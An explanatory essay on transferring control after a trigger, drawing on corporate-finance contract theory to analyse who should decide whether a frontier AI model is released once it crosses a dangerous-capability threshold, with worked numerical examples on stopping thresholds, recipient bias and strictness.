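# Bias and competence of the party that receives control after a trigger

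## What changes hands when a trigger is met, and who receives it

Some contracts and rules transfer a decision from one party to another when a condition is met. A company's managers run the company until it misses a loan payment, and then its lenders may decide whether it stays open. Similarly, under several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), a developer decides how to train and release its models until one of them shows a dangerous ability, and then someone else has a say. The condition is the trigger, the party that decides before it is met is the incumbent, and the party that decides afterward is the recipient.

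Economists have studied arrangements that transfer control after a trigger since the 1980s, mostly in loans and start-up finance. Much of what they found depends on who receives control. A lender may close a firm that would be worth more if it stayed open. A safety board may block a harmless model because its members would take the blame for approving a dangerous one, or approve a dangerous model because they could not understand the test results.

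### Why the decision moves at all

If people could foresee every case, they could write what economists call a complete contract, which specifies what to do in each one, and nobody would need to take over anything. Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, as Oliver Hart stressed in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017). His example is a power plant that buys coal for many years from the mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years on, ash turns out to be the one that matters, because high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The contract has no clause on ash, so the mine's owner chooses which coal to supply. Hart and his co-author Sanford Grossman called this the residual control right, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract omits, and they defined ownership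 as holding that right.

The parties cannot list every case in advance, but they can choose who will decide when an unlisted one arises. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) applies this idea to company finance. Nobody drafting a contract between IBM and Microsoft in 1980 could have written a sensible clause about the rise of the internet. But investors and managers can agree beforehand on a decision process, and ordinary company finance already contains one. Roughly, shareholders hold the decision rights while the firm can pay its debts, and creditors acquire them when it defaults.

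A missed payment makes a good trigger because both sides can see it, but lenders and investors use earlier ones too. Many loans carry covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below some multiple of earnings. When a firm breaks one, the lender gains the right to demand its money back, and *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms* (2026) treats that as a shift of control to creditors well outside bankruptcy. Venture capital contracts go further. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 investments in 119 young companies, and Hart reports their finding that investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, with no missed payment involved. (The pattern broadly fits a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which control depends on how events turn out.)

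AI developers face a worse version of the coal mine's problem, because they cannot list a model's capabilities before training it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that might cause severe harm, therefore relies on measured thresholds, labelled High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to open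 the most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers at first.

That trigger transferred much less control than a loan default does. Under the OpenAI framework, an internal group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. Crossing the threshold adds requirements and reviewers but leaves the incumbent in charge unless the board steps in. In the September announcement that Astra was Critical, OpenAI itself also judged the safeguards good enough for release. The details may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, still describes possible review by the internal group and oversight by a board committee. It is worth checking whether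 crossing a threshold in any AI policy transfers the decision to another party or only adds requirements.

### When stopping is right

Whoever holds the decision can make a false halt, stopping something that should have continued, or a missed halt, letting something continue that should have stopped. The two errors are rarely equally harmful.

Suppose a model is ready for release. If it is harmless, release yields a benefit B. If it is harmful, release causes a harm H. Call the probability that it is harmful p, and count stopping as zero. Then continuing is worth

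(1 − p)B − pH

on average. This is positive when B is greater than p(B + H), that is, when p is below B/(B + H). That fraction is the stopping threshold: the probability of serious harm above which a decision-maker should stop, provided that B and H count everybody's gains and losses equally.

With a benefit of B = 1 and a harm of H = 100, the threshold for stopping is a 1/101 chance of harm, or about 1%. It rises to about 9% if the harm is ten times the benefit and falls to about 0.1% if the harm is a thousand times the benefit. Ratios of this size are realistic for AI. The OpenAI framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a release were worth $2 billion and the harm came to $200 billion, stopping would be right at a 1% chance of harm.

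With these stakes, a recipient that stops at 1% is making no mistake, though it may look timid, particularly to the people whose product it has stopped. A recipient is biased toward stopping only if its threshold is lower than the one that weighs everyone's gains and losses equally. For example, stopping at 0.1% is biased if the correct threshold is 1%, but not if the correct threshold is 0.1%.

This makes it hard to judge a recipient by its record. If a thousand models each have a 2% chance of being harmful, and B is still 1 and H is still 100, an unbiased recipient stops all of them. About 980 would have done no harm, so 98% of the halts are false in hindsight, and together they lose 980. The other 20 halts prevent harm of 2,000, which leaves a net gain of 1,020. The recipient was right to stop every model on the evidence it had. A high share of false halts is therefore weak evidence of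 bias. The probability of harm at which the recipient chose to stop would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom know it.

The calculation leaves out at least two things that matter in practice.

- H should cover only the harm that stopping prevents. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping this one may prevent little. The OpenAI framework has a clause for that case. It lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, on condition that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI announces it publicly.

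- Many halts are pauses, and a pause costs less than B. Suppose a pause costs 0.1 and further testing during it settles whether the model is harmful. Pausing then beats immediate release whenever 100p exceeds 0.1, which means at any probability above 0.1%. So the case for a short delay can be strong where the case for a permanent stop is weak.

### What it wants, what it knows, what it can do

The formula also helps separate three questions about a recipient that people tend to conflate when they call it "too cautious" or "captured".

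A recipient weighs B and H according to its own interests. One that bears all of the harm, through blame or legal liability, but gets only a tenth of the benefit has a threshold of 0.1/100.1, about 0.1%. It will stop a model with a 0.5% chance of harm, even though release would produce an average net benefit of roughly 0.5 across everyone affected. An incumbent can have the opposite bias. A developer that collects the whole benefit and bears a tenth of the harm has a threshold of about 9%, so it will release a model with a 5% chance of harm, at an average net loss of about 4 across everyone affected.

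The recipient's knowledge affects p, its estimate of the risk. A recipient may weigh gains and losses perfectly, with a threshold of 1%, and still stop wrongly because it puts the risk at 3% when a competent reading of the same tests would give 0.5%. From outside, this looks exactly like bias, since either one stops a model that should have gone ahead. Better test results will help a recipient that misjudges the risk, but they will do little for one that understands the risk and cares only about its own exposure.

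The recipient's skills determine whether it has any options besides "stop" and "continue". Suppose a model has a 98% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 2% chance of causing a harm of 100. Full release is worth 0.98 − 2, or about −1, so stopping, which is worth 0, is better. If someone with the right skills could restrict the model so as to keep 60% of the benefit and cut the possible harm to 10, restricted release would be worth 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 10, or about 0.39, which is better than either full release or stopping. A recipient can choose restricted release only if it has operating know-how, the skill to run, repair or partly restrict the thing it controls, which is different from the skill of judging whether that thing is dangerous. OpenAI partly restricted Astra in this way by limiting who could use its advanced cyber functions, and the people who built the model designed those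 limits.

Hart points out that buying the coal mine gives the power plant the right to order low-ash coal, but that this right isn't worth much if only the present manager can run the mine, because she can demand a huge raise before she complies. Formal control over an asset is only as useful as the recipient's ability to operate it or find someone else who can. This seems likely to matter more for AI than for coal, because so few people know how to operate a frontier model safely.

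### Judging the halt and judging the rule

A good arrangement can still include a halt that wastes value. In Hart's example, a mine's assets will earn $100 next year and nothing after that. The manager owes the investor $80 now but has only $40, so she defaults and control passes to the investor. He can liquidate the firm, which means closing it and selling what it owns, for $60. The mine is worth $100 if it stays open, so liquidation destroys $40.

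In Hart's model, renegotiation, a bargain after the trigger in which the recipient accepts something other than its first choice, doesn't keep the mine open. Both sides would gain if the investor left it open in return for, say, $70 next year. But the manager can pocket the mine's earnings, and the investor won't be able to make her pay next year because the assets will be worthless by then. Since her promise isn't credible and the $40 she has now is less than the $60 he can get by liquidating, he liquidates.

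Once the manager has defaulted, liquidating the mine is wasteful, and a court or politician might then want to forbid it. But the manager repays only because she wants to keep control of the mine. If the investor had no right to liquidate, the manager would have no reason to pay him, even in good years, so he would not lend. To extend Hart's example, suppose the mine earns enough to pay in nine cases out of ten. The right to liquidate then wastes $40 in the tenth case, or $4 on average, but the mine might not get funded without it.

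The prospect of losing control also changes how hard the incumbent works. Hart suggests this may be why venture capitalists take over when a company does badly and not when it does well, even though a brilliant founder may be the wrong person to run a large, successful firm. Founders who expected to lose their jobs if the company succeeded would have less reason to pursue success, and might even doctor the accounts to make a good year look bad. An AI trigger creates the opposite incentive. A developer that expects to lose control over a model if it is dangerous has a reason to make it safer, but also to make it look safer than it is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who runs the tests.

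We can judge a rule in two ways. One is to assume the trigger has been met and compare stopping with continuing, as the formula above does. The other is to compare whole arrangements before anyone knows whether the trigger will be met, counting the loans, effort and safety work that each brings about. A rule can fail the first test and still pass the second. This doesn't justify every wasteful halt, and anyone who defends one on these grounds should show what the incumbent did differently because of the rule.

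### Who might receive control over an AI model

Proposals for AI mostly name four kinds of recipient. An internal group, such as the Safety Advisory Group in OpenAI's framework, is made up of the developer's own staff, who know the model well but work for the incumbent. A board committee is made up of directors who oversee management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) sets out plans for an independent one under Zico Kolter. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests models and safeguards, such as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce or Goodfire, which have all signed agreements with OpenAI according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A government agency could hold the release decision by law, although OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the weaker request for public institutions that can evaluate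 models before deployment.

The party with the power to decide may not be the one that knows the most. A board can overrule a chief executive, but it depends heavily on what management tells it. The four evaluators have specialist skill, but the terms that OpenAI announced in November 2026 give them only access to information about its models and a route to publish findings. They have no vote on release, which remains OpenAI's decision for now. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

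## What the recipient wants: creditors, private benefits and blame

A recipient can read the evidence correctly and still make the wrong decision because it counts some gains and ignores others. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, gave this problem its standard economic form by asking who should control a project when the person running it and the person paying for it want different things.

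### The entrepreneur who cannot pay

In their model, an entrepreneur has an idea but no money, and an investor has money and cares only about cash. The entrepreneur cares about cash too, but she also gets a private benefit, a gain from continuing the project that she cannot transfer to anyone else. Hart's examples include the satisfaction of working on one's own idea and the reputation that comes with success. He also lists less innocent ones, such as hiring incompetent friends or steering the project's business to companies the entrepreneur owns.

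Events happen in this order:

1. The investor pays the project's cost and the two sign a contract.
2. Both of them see whether the project is in a good state or a bad one. A court can't verify the state, so the contract can't depend on it. But a court can verify a signal that usually matches the state, such as earnings.
3. Whoever has control chooses what to do, say continue or liquidate. The contract can't specify this choice either, but it can specify who makes it after each signal.
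4. The cash comes in and they divide it.

This example illustrates the conflict, using numbers that fit the simplified version of the model in Itay Goldstein's Wharton lecture slides *Financial Contracting*. Suppose liquidation always raises 60 in cash. In the good state, continuing yields 50 in cash and a private benefit of 30, for a total of 80, so continuing is better. In the bad state, continuing yields only 10 in cash and the same private benefit, for a total of 40, so liquidation is better. The two states are equally likely, the signal is always accurate, and the investor receives all the cash.

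If the investor always decides, he always liquidates. In the good state, he gains 10 by doing so and the entrepreneur loses 30, so together they lose 20. She would pay him 10 or more not to liquidate, but they can't make that bargain because she has no money and can't transfer her enjoyment of the work to him.

If the entrepreneur always has control, she will want to continue in both states, but in the bad state the investor can pay her to stop. Liquidation is worth 50 more to him than continuing, and she will accept anything above 30, so they agree to liquidate. In the model, she has all the bargaining power because many investors compete to fund her, so she charges him the full 50 and leaves him with the 10 he would have had anyway. They make the right decision in both states, but he receives only 30 on average and won't fund a project that costs more than that.

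The third arrangement uses the signal. She decides after a good one and he decides after a bad one.

| Who decides | Investor's cash, on average | Total value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The investor, always | 60 | 60 |
| The entrepreneur, always | 30 | 70 |
| The entrepreneur after a good signal, the investor after a bad one | 55 | 70 |

Which of these is best depends on what the project costs. If it costs up to 30, the entrepreneur can keep control throughout. Between 30 and 55, the investor will pay only if she gives up control after a bad signal. Between 55 and 60, he will pay only if he always decides, and both must accept needless liquidations in the good state.

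The signal is useful because the entrepreneur never wants to stop and the investor always does. If one party's interests always favored the better choice, the contract could give that party permanent control instead.

### The missing condition

There are other arrangements besides these three. Jukka Vauhkonen showed in a 2002 comment that Aghion and Bolton's main result about contingent control (control that depends on the signal) holds only under an extra condition. He reprinted the comment in *Essays on financial contracting* (2004).

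His argument starts from an arrangement that Aghion and Bolton already allowed. Suppose the investor always decides, but the entrepreneur owns a sixth of the cash. In the good state, liquidation would then give the investor 50 and the entrepreneur 10. Before, she had no money to offer him, but now she can offer to surrender her share if he continues the project, which would also give him 50. He loses nothing by agreeing, and she gives up 10 in cash for a private benefit of 30.

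But she also keeps her sixth in the bad state, where no one needs persuading, so the investor gets 50 on average, compared with 55 under contingent control. On these numbers, a project costing 52 seems to need contingent control, and Aghion and Bolton concluded that contingent control is strictly better for a range of costs.

Vauhkonen changed one detail of the contract, so that the entrepreneur gets the share only after a good signal. The investor then gets 50 in the good state and 60 in the bad one, or 55 on average, the same as under contingent control. If the signal is sometimes wrong, contingent control can be worse. When a bad project is labeled good, contingent control lets the entrepreneur decide, and the investor gets 10. Under Vauhkonen's contract, the investor liquidates the project and keeps five-sixths of 60, which is 50.

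So contingent control beats investor control only if

cash from continuing in the bad state > cash from liquidating in the bad state × (cash from continuing in the good state ÷ cash from liquidating in the good state).

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 50, so the condition fails. It also fails in Aghion and Bolton's numerical example, by 25. When liquidation raises the same amount in both states, as it does here, the condition holds only if continuation earns more cash in the bad state than in the good one. That is possible if the private benefit collapses in the bad state, but it would be odd for a bad state to bring in more cash.

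The comment weakens the claim that contracts transfer control after bad news solely because of the central conflict between cash and private benefits, since an incumbent who has something to trade may do about as well as one who keeps control. But the conflict remains, and the comment doesn't show that contingent control is a mistake.

Yerramilli (2011), in *Moral hazard, hold-up, and the optimal allocation of control rights*, raises a different objection, that Aghion and Bolton's model cannot explain why investors take over in bad states and never in good ones. His explanation doesn't depend on private benefits. It relies on a possibility their model leaves out, that a party with control may threaten to do something it doesn't want to do. An investor who can liquidate a healthy firm may threaten to do so to get a larger share of its future earnings. A manager who expects this will put in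 less effort, because the investor will take part of what she creates. Leaving her in control after good performance protects her from the threat.

The protection has a drawback, because performance is an imperfect guide to a firm's state. Suppose 40% of firms are in a good state and the performance measure is right 80% of the time. Then about 27% of the firms that report good performance are in a bad state, and their managers can refuse to liquidate until the investor pays them off. Yerramilli finds that the best arrangement can be contingent control or permanent investor control, but never permanent manager control. Contingent control becomes more attractive as the performance measure gets more accurate.

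### Disagreement in place of private benefits

Private benefits were Aghion and Bolton's second idea. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that in the first version the entrepreneur and the investor disagreed about the project's chances, and the entrepreneur was usually more optimistic. She would try to keep control in the situations where they disagreed most and give it up where they disagreed least. Almost all of Aghion and Bolton's colleagues advised them to drop this approach. Bolton writes that theorists at the time were not ready to accept both incomplete contracts and differences of opinion in one paper.

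Bolton now sees the notion of private benefits as somewhat vague. He also reports a technical objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that if both parties can see the state, a suitable procedure can induce them to reveal it to a court, so the contract could depend on it after all.

The discarded disagreement version may describe disputes over AI at least as well as the published one, because a developer and a safety body can care equally about the public and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But it would be a poor guide to who should decide. It leaves the optimist in control exactly where the optimist and the investor disagree most. That makes sense when those two bear all the consequences, but much less sense when an over-optimistic developer can harm other people.

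### The flat debt claim

In Aghion and Bolton's model, the investor liquidates wrongly because he ignores the private benefit. He does so in the example above even though he owns all of the project's cash, however much it makes. The model therefore doesn't show that creditors liquidate too readily because debt pays them a fixed sum.

Goldstein points out that control changes hands in Aghion and Bolton's model because the state is bad, whether or not the firm has defaulted. This is easy to miss because Aghion and Bolton present their result as an account of how standard debt allocates control, and creditors do take over in bad times. Goldstein adds that the model makes no strong predictions about how the parties divide the cash.

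A creditor can favor liquidation even when it has no private benefit at stake, because it receives at most the amount of the debt and any extra earnings go to the shareholders. Suppose liquidating a firm raises 60, while continuing yields either 120 or 20 with equal odds. Continuing is worth 70 on average, so the firm should stay open. But if the firm owes 60, the creditor recovers the full 60 by liquidating, compared with an average of 40 if the firm continues (60 if things go well and 20 if they don't). The creditor therefore liquidates, and an expected value of 10 is lost.

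If the debt rises to 100, the creditor still gets only 60 from liquidation, because the assets are worth no more than that. Continuing gives it either 100 or 20, which also averages 60, so it is willing to continue, and with a slightly larger debt it would prefer continuing to liquidation.

| Debt | Creditor's payoff from liquidating | Creditor's average payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
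| 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 60 | 70 |

A creditor with a flat claim will not necessarily destroy value by closing the firm. Its incentive depends on how large the claim is compared with the value of the assets. A creditor with a very small claim is safe either way and has no reason to close the firm. If the claim is very large, the creditor owns most of the upside and thinks much like a shareholder. The incentive to close is strongest when the debt equals what liquidation would raise, because the creditor can then recover everything by closing the firm and gains nothing if the firm continues and does better.

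Shareholders have the opposite bias, toward keeping the firm open. If continuing yields either 80 or 0, equally likely, it is worth 40 on average, so liquidating for 60 is better. But if the firm owes 60, shareholders get nothing from liquidation and 10 on average from continuing, so they would keep it open.

Hart gives a starker example of a creditor that destroys value. A firm has 50 in cash, and its manager wants to keep as much as possible in case of an emergency. The firm owes a creditor 20, but the manager pays only 10. Hart assumes that the other 10 lapses unless the creditor intervenes, which costs 18, and that the creditor can make the firm cover that cost. If the creditor does intervene, it takes 28 and ends up 10 better off. The shareholder ends up about 16 worse off, since that money could have carried the firm through an emergency or come back later as a dividend. The creditor's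 action costs the two of them about 6 on balance, and it is still in the creditor's interest. (Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole built a theory in which this toughness is useful.)

The debt case and the private-benefit case also differ in how easily the parties can fix them. In the firm with a debt of 60, the shareholders could offer to raise the debt to 110 if the creditor agrees to wait. The creditor would then get 110 or 20, an average of 65, which beats 60. The shareholders would get 10 or nothing, an average of 5, which beats the zero they get from liquidation. Both sides gain and nobody needs any cash today, provided that a court will enforce the new promise. (In Hart's coal mine this was the obstacle, because the manager could pocket next year's earnings.)

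Aghion and Bolton's entrepreneur cannot make such an offer when the investor already owns all the cash. Continuing in the good state yields 50 in money, all of which goes to him, but he wants 60. The remaining value is the entrepreneur's private benefit, which she cannot transfer to him.

Bolton cites a finding by Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi that borrowers and lenders renegotiate more than 90% of long-term corporate debt before it matures. But firms sometimes have reason to make renegotiation hard. In a model by Bolton and David Scharfstein, a manager who can easily renegotiate is tempted to default on purpose. Borrowing from many creditors at once discourages this because it is difficult to get them all to agree, but it also makes relief harder to get for a firm that really cannot pay.

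### A safety body that gets blame and no credit

A body that decides whether to release AI models can have the investor's bias even though it has no loan to recover. Its members face hearings and perhaps the end of their careers if a model they approved kills people, but the developer takes the credit if the model turns out to be enormously useful. Like a creditor, the body also gains no more from a spectacular success than from a modest one.

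Suppose the body gives the benefit B a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives the harm H its full weight. Its stopping threshold is then no longer B/(B + H) but

wB/(wB + H).

With the earlier stakes (a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100), a body that gives the benefit only a tenth of its full weight has a threshold for stopping a model of about 0.1% instead of about 1%. A body that gives the benefit no weight will stop any model that carries any risk.

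The threshold depends on the ratio of the two weights. If the members also feel only a tenth of the harm, it returns to about 1%, and they will decide as an unbiased body would. Civil servants who feel little about either outcome may therefore decide better than people who feel strongly about only one.

The first body wrongly stops models with risks between 0.1% and 1%, while the developer, which has the opposite bias and a threshold of about 9%, wrongly approves models with risks between 1% and 9%. If models were spread evenly across all levels of risk, the developer's bias would cause about 80 times as much loss as the first body's. That assumption probably understates the relative loss from the first body's caution, because there are likely to be many more low-risk models than high-risk ones. If there were instead as many models between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, spread evenly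 on a logarithmic scale, the developer's bias would cause about four times as much loss. If nearly all models fell in the lower range, excessive caution could cause the greater loss.

### Where the comparison with investors fails

In Aghion and Bolton's model, the ignored benefit belongs to the entrepreneur, who takes part in the bargaining and knows what continuing is worth to her. Many of the benefits of an AI release go to people who have no part in the decision. Suppose the developer keeps half of the benefit as profit and its customers get the other half. Even a very rich developer would then pay no more than half of what release is worth, so its offer would understate the value of release. Giving the entrepreneur enough money solves the problem in the model, but the same remedy would fail with the developer, because it has no reason to bid on its customers' behalf.

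A safety body should not accept payment for its approval. When an investor sells his consent to an entrepreneur, they bear all the consequences themselves, so a deal they both like is an improvement. But the harm from a dangerous model falls mostly on other people. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing a harm of 100, and releasing it would leave society worse off by about 2 on average after counting its benefits. Stopping it is then right. But if the body's members feel a tenth of the harm as blame, they expect to lose only 0.3 by approving it, while a developer who receives half of the benefit expects to gain about 0.49. The developer could pay the members 0.4, which would leave both sides better off and the public worse off.

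A body that could take payment would also have a reason to threaten harmless models, as the investor in Yerramilli's model threatens healthy firms. So a developer mostly can't use the kind of bargain that often saves a firm from an impatient creditor. It can still offer concessions on the release itself, such as tighter access or closer monitoring, which are legitimate because they reduce the harm.

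Another difference favours the safety body. Aghion and Bolton count the entrepreneur's private benefit as a real gain, so an investor who ignores it makes a mistake. Some of a developer's private gains deserve less weight. For instance, the prestige a developer gains by releasing a powerful model first is largely prestige that its rival loses, so a safety body that ignores it is hardly biased.

### Officials who want to avoid complaints

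Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, describes how fear of blame can make officials stop too little. The officials in her model are otherwise public-spirited but want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of public view.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (Leaver, 2002), an earlier version of the work, explains how a regulated firm can exploit this. Regulators serve for a fixed term and then need another job, so they care about looking competent to future employers. The firm publicises the quality of decisions that go against it but has no reason to publicise a mistake in its favour. Regulators who expect this will side with the firm more often than they should, at least if their terms are short enough that the next job matters a lot to them.

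Leaver tested the theory on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. She found that where commissioners served longer terms, they reviewed prices more often and households paid lower bills. This fits the theory, since commissioners with longer terms worry less about their next job. It fits less well with capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, because one might expect longer terms to make capture worse by giving the industry more time to win commissioners over. Leaver rejects the capture hypothesis based on these data and concludes that designing agencies mainly to prevent capture can be the wrong approach.

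The evidence is an association across states, and states that choose long terms may differ in other ways that affect electricity bills. Setting prices is also very different from deciding whether to release a dangerous product, because a slightly high electricity price will never cause a disaster. Still, the mechanism, in which an official's bias depends on which mistakes people hear about, seems general enough to take seriously.

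Suppose a body is blamed 100 times as much for a missed halt as for a false halt, but only when the mistake comes to light. If both kinds of mistake always come to light, its stopping threshold is about 1%, which is correct for the stakes used above. If only a tenth of false halts come to light, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and the body is too cautious. If only a tenth of missed halts come to light, the threshold rises to about 9% and the body is too permissive.

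It is hard to say which case applies to AI. A false halt is difficult to prove because nobody sees what the blocked model would have done. But the developer will complain loudly, possibly even if the halt was justified, and it has the staff and money to keep complaining for a long time. A missed halt will be obvious if it ends in a catastrophe, but slower harms may be difficult to trace to one model, let alone to the people who approved it.

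The length of an official's term also matters, because the developer complains in the same week as the decision, while the harms from a bad approval may appear much later. If nine-tenths of those harms appear only after the official has left, and former officials escape blame, the official's threshold is about 9%, even if the public eventually learns of every mistake.

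## When a bias toward stopping is the purpose

A recipient that stops too readily can make the incumbent behave better beforehand. Managers who expect harsh creditors to take over after a bad year will try hard to avoid one. They would try less hard if the people taking over closed only the firms that deserved to close. So a designer might deliberately choose a biased recipient.

Dewatripont and Tirole's *A Theory of Debt and Equity* (1994) uses this idea to explain why companies issue both shares and debt. Managers dislike interference, and how readily an investor interferes depends on what the investor stands to receive. Shareholders lean toward continuing and mostly leave managers alone, while creditors, whose claim is fixed, lean toward stopping. If shareholders have control after good results and creditors have it after poor ones, managers face less interference when they do well.

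A bonus seems a simpler way to motivate managers, and Hart objects to some older theories of debt because a well-designed bonus would have the same effect. In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, the mix of shares and debt motivates managers alongside pay, which seems plausible for managers who care more about running their company than about money. The drawback is that creditors harsh enough to frighten managers will sometimes close a firm that should have stayed open.

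### How a harsh creditor gets a firm funded

In Hart's full example, the firm could not have started without the creditor who spends 18 to collect 10 and leaves the investors worse off as a group.

Investors must put up 56. The firm soon earns 50, and then a calamity strikes, such as a lawsuit, which costs anything from 0 to 200 to survive, with every amount equally likely. If the firm survives, it earns another 90, so investors want to rescue it only when the rescue costs less than 90. The manager cares only about survival, so no bonus can sway him. He wants to hoard the first 50 because, together with the 90 he can borrow against future earnings, it would let the firm survive any calamity costing up to 140.

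An investor with the right to intervene can force him to hand over the cash, but doing so costs 18.

| Who can force a payout | What the manager pays out early | What the firm is worth to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 49 |
| A shareholder | 10 | 52.25 |
| A shareholder, and a creditor with a claim of 20 | 20 | 56 |

The firm would be worth 70.25 if the manager paid out all 50, but none of these arrangements gets him to do that. Only the arrangement with the creditor covers the 56 that investors must put up.

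The shareholder is easy to satisfy because, if the calamity turns out to be cheap, she receives the cash remaining in the firm as a dividend. Once the manager has paid out 10, seizing the rest would gain her exactly the 18 it costs, so she leaves him alone. The creditor gets nothing from cash that stays in the firm. If the manager underpays by even a little, the creditor intervenes and takes both the shortfall and the 18 from the firm. The manager therefore pays the full 20, and the creditor never has to intervene.

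Discipline has little downside here because the manager can be certain of avoiding the trigger by paying what the firm owes. An AI developer can make a dangerous result less likely but usually can't rule it out, so a strict recipient will sometimes have to act.

### What strictness gets from a developer

Suppose continuing is worth 1 to a developer and stopping is worth 0. Taking care in building a model subtracts 0.3 from the developer's payoff either way, but cuts the chance that the model meets the trigger from 50% to 10%. Half of the models that meet the trigger are acceptable on closer inspection, and all the models that don't meet it are acceptable.

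A strict recipient stops every model that meets the trigger. A selective one inspects them, makes no mistakes, and stops only the unacceptable half.

| Recipient | Developer's payoff with care | Developer's payoff without care |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Selective | 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.75 |

The developer takes care if the recipient is strict and doesn't if the recipient is selective. With care, 10% of models meet the trigger and half of those are acceptable, so the strict recipient wrongly stops 5% of all models. The selective recipient never makes a wrong decision, but a quarter of the models the developer produces are unacceptable, compared with 5% under the strict recipient.

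Care reduces the chance of meeting the trigger by 40 percentage points, so it is worth giving up 0.3 for care only if the developer loses at least 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, when it meets the trigger. The developer loses 1 under the strict recipient and 0.5 on average under the selective one. If a recipient let through half of the acceptable models, the developer would lose 0.75 on average, just enough to make care worthwhile, and the recipient would wrongly stop only 2.5% of all models. A stricter recipient would wrongly stop more models without inducing any more care.

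This doesn't yet show that the care is worthwhile. If only the developer gains or loses anything, the strict recipient produces 0.6 and the selective one 0.75, so the strict recipient is the worse choice. The selective recipient already catches every unacceptable model, and the 0.3 the developer would put into care would mainly serve to avoid having models stopped.

Strictness is worthwhile if unacceptable models do enough harm before anyone stops them, for instance if a criminal steals one or one attacks an outside system during testing. Let h be the average harm each unacceptable model does this way, and suppose it falls on the public. The strict recipient then produces 0.6 − 0.05h and the selective one 0.75 − 0.25h, so strictness is better once h exceeds 0.75. If the worst outcome is a harm of 100, as in the earlier examples, a 1% chance that an unacceptable model causes it before the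 halt is enough to make strictness better. A similar calculation applies if the selective recipient sometimes misses a dangerous model.

So the case for a biased recipient is strongest when the final check comes late or is unreliable. If a recipient can catch every dangerous model before it does any harm, there is much less reason to want a strict one.

### Why an unbiased recipient can't just promise to be strict

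A recipient that prefers to stop models can credibly threaten to stop every model that meets the trigger, because it will want to carry out the threat. An unbiased recipient could make the same threat, but it would want to let an acceptable model through. By the time the model met the trigger, the developer would already have taken care or failed to, and stopping the model wouldn't change that. The developer would foresee this, so the threat would have no effect.

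Economists know this argument best from central banking. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and raises employment, so a central bank that cares about jobs is tempted to let inflation rise. Workers and firms anticipate this and agree on higher wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation without any gain in employment. Promising low inflation doesn't help, because everyone can see that the bank will later want to break the promise.

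Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who minds inflation more than society does. Workers and firms believe such a person will keep inflation low, so they agree to lower wages. But when a large supply shock hits, such as a jump in the price of oil, the banker keeps inflation too steady and lets employment swing too much. Rogoff found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

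A simplified version shows why the weight on inflation should be finite. Suppose an extra point of unexpected inflation raises employment by one point. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and a target one point above normal. If the bank held inflation at zero, shocks would move employment up or down by two points with equal odds. The banker minimizes the same loss as society but may multiply the inflation term by some weight.

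| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Swing in employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1.00 | ±1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | ±1.33 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 0.25 | ±1.60 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 0.10 | ±1.82 | 4.35 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.00 | 5.00 |

With these numbers, a weight of about 2 is best, and a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than an unbiased one. A small bias does little harm because it changes the response to shocks only slightly, and small departures from the best response matter little. As the bias grows, there is less inflation left to remove, and the swings in employment do more damage.

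The same applies to a safety body's stopping threshold. With the earlier stakes, lowering it from the unbiased 1% to 0.9% stops additional models worth less than 0.1 each on average. Lowering it to 0.1% also stops models worth up to about 0.9 each. A designer who wants discipline should therefore start with a small bias and look for evidence that developers respond before adding more.

A strict safety body can also face a problem like the oil shock. Suppose hospitals are under cyberattack and the best available defense is a model that has just met the trigger. A body chosen for its dislike of risk may stop the model anyway. An override clause would help, but developers will take less care if they expect someone to use the override whenever a halt is inconvenient.

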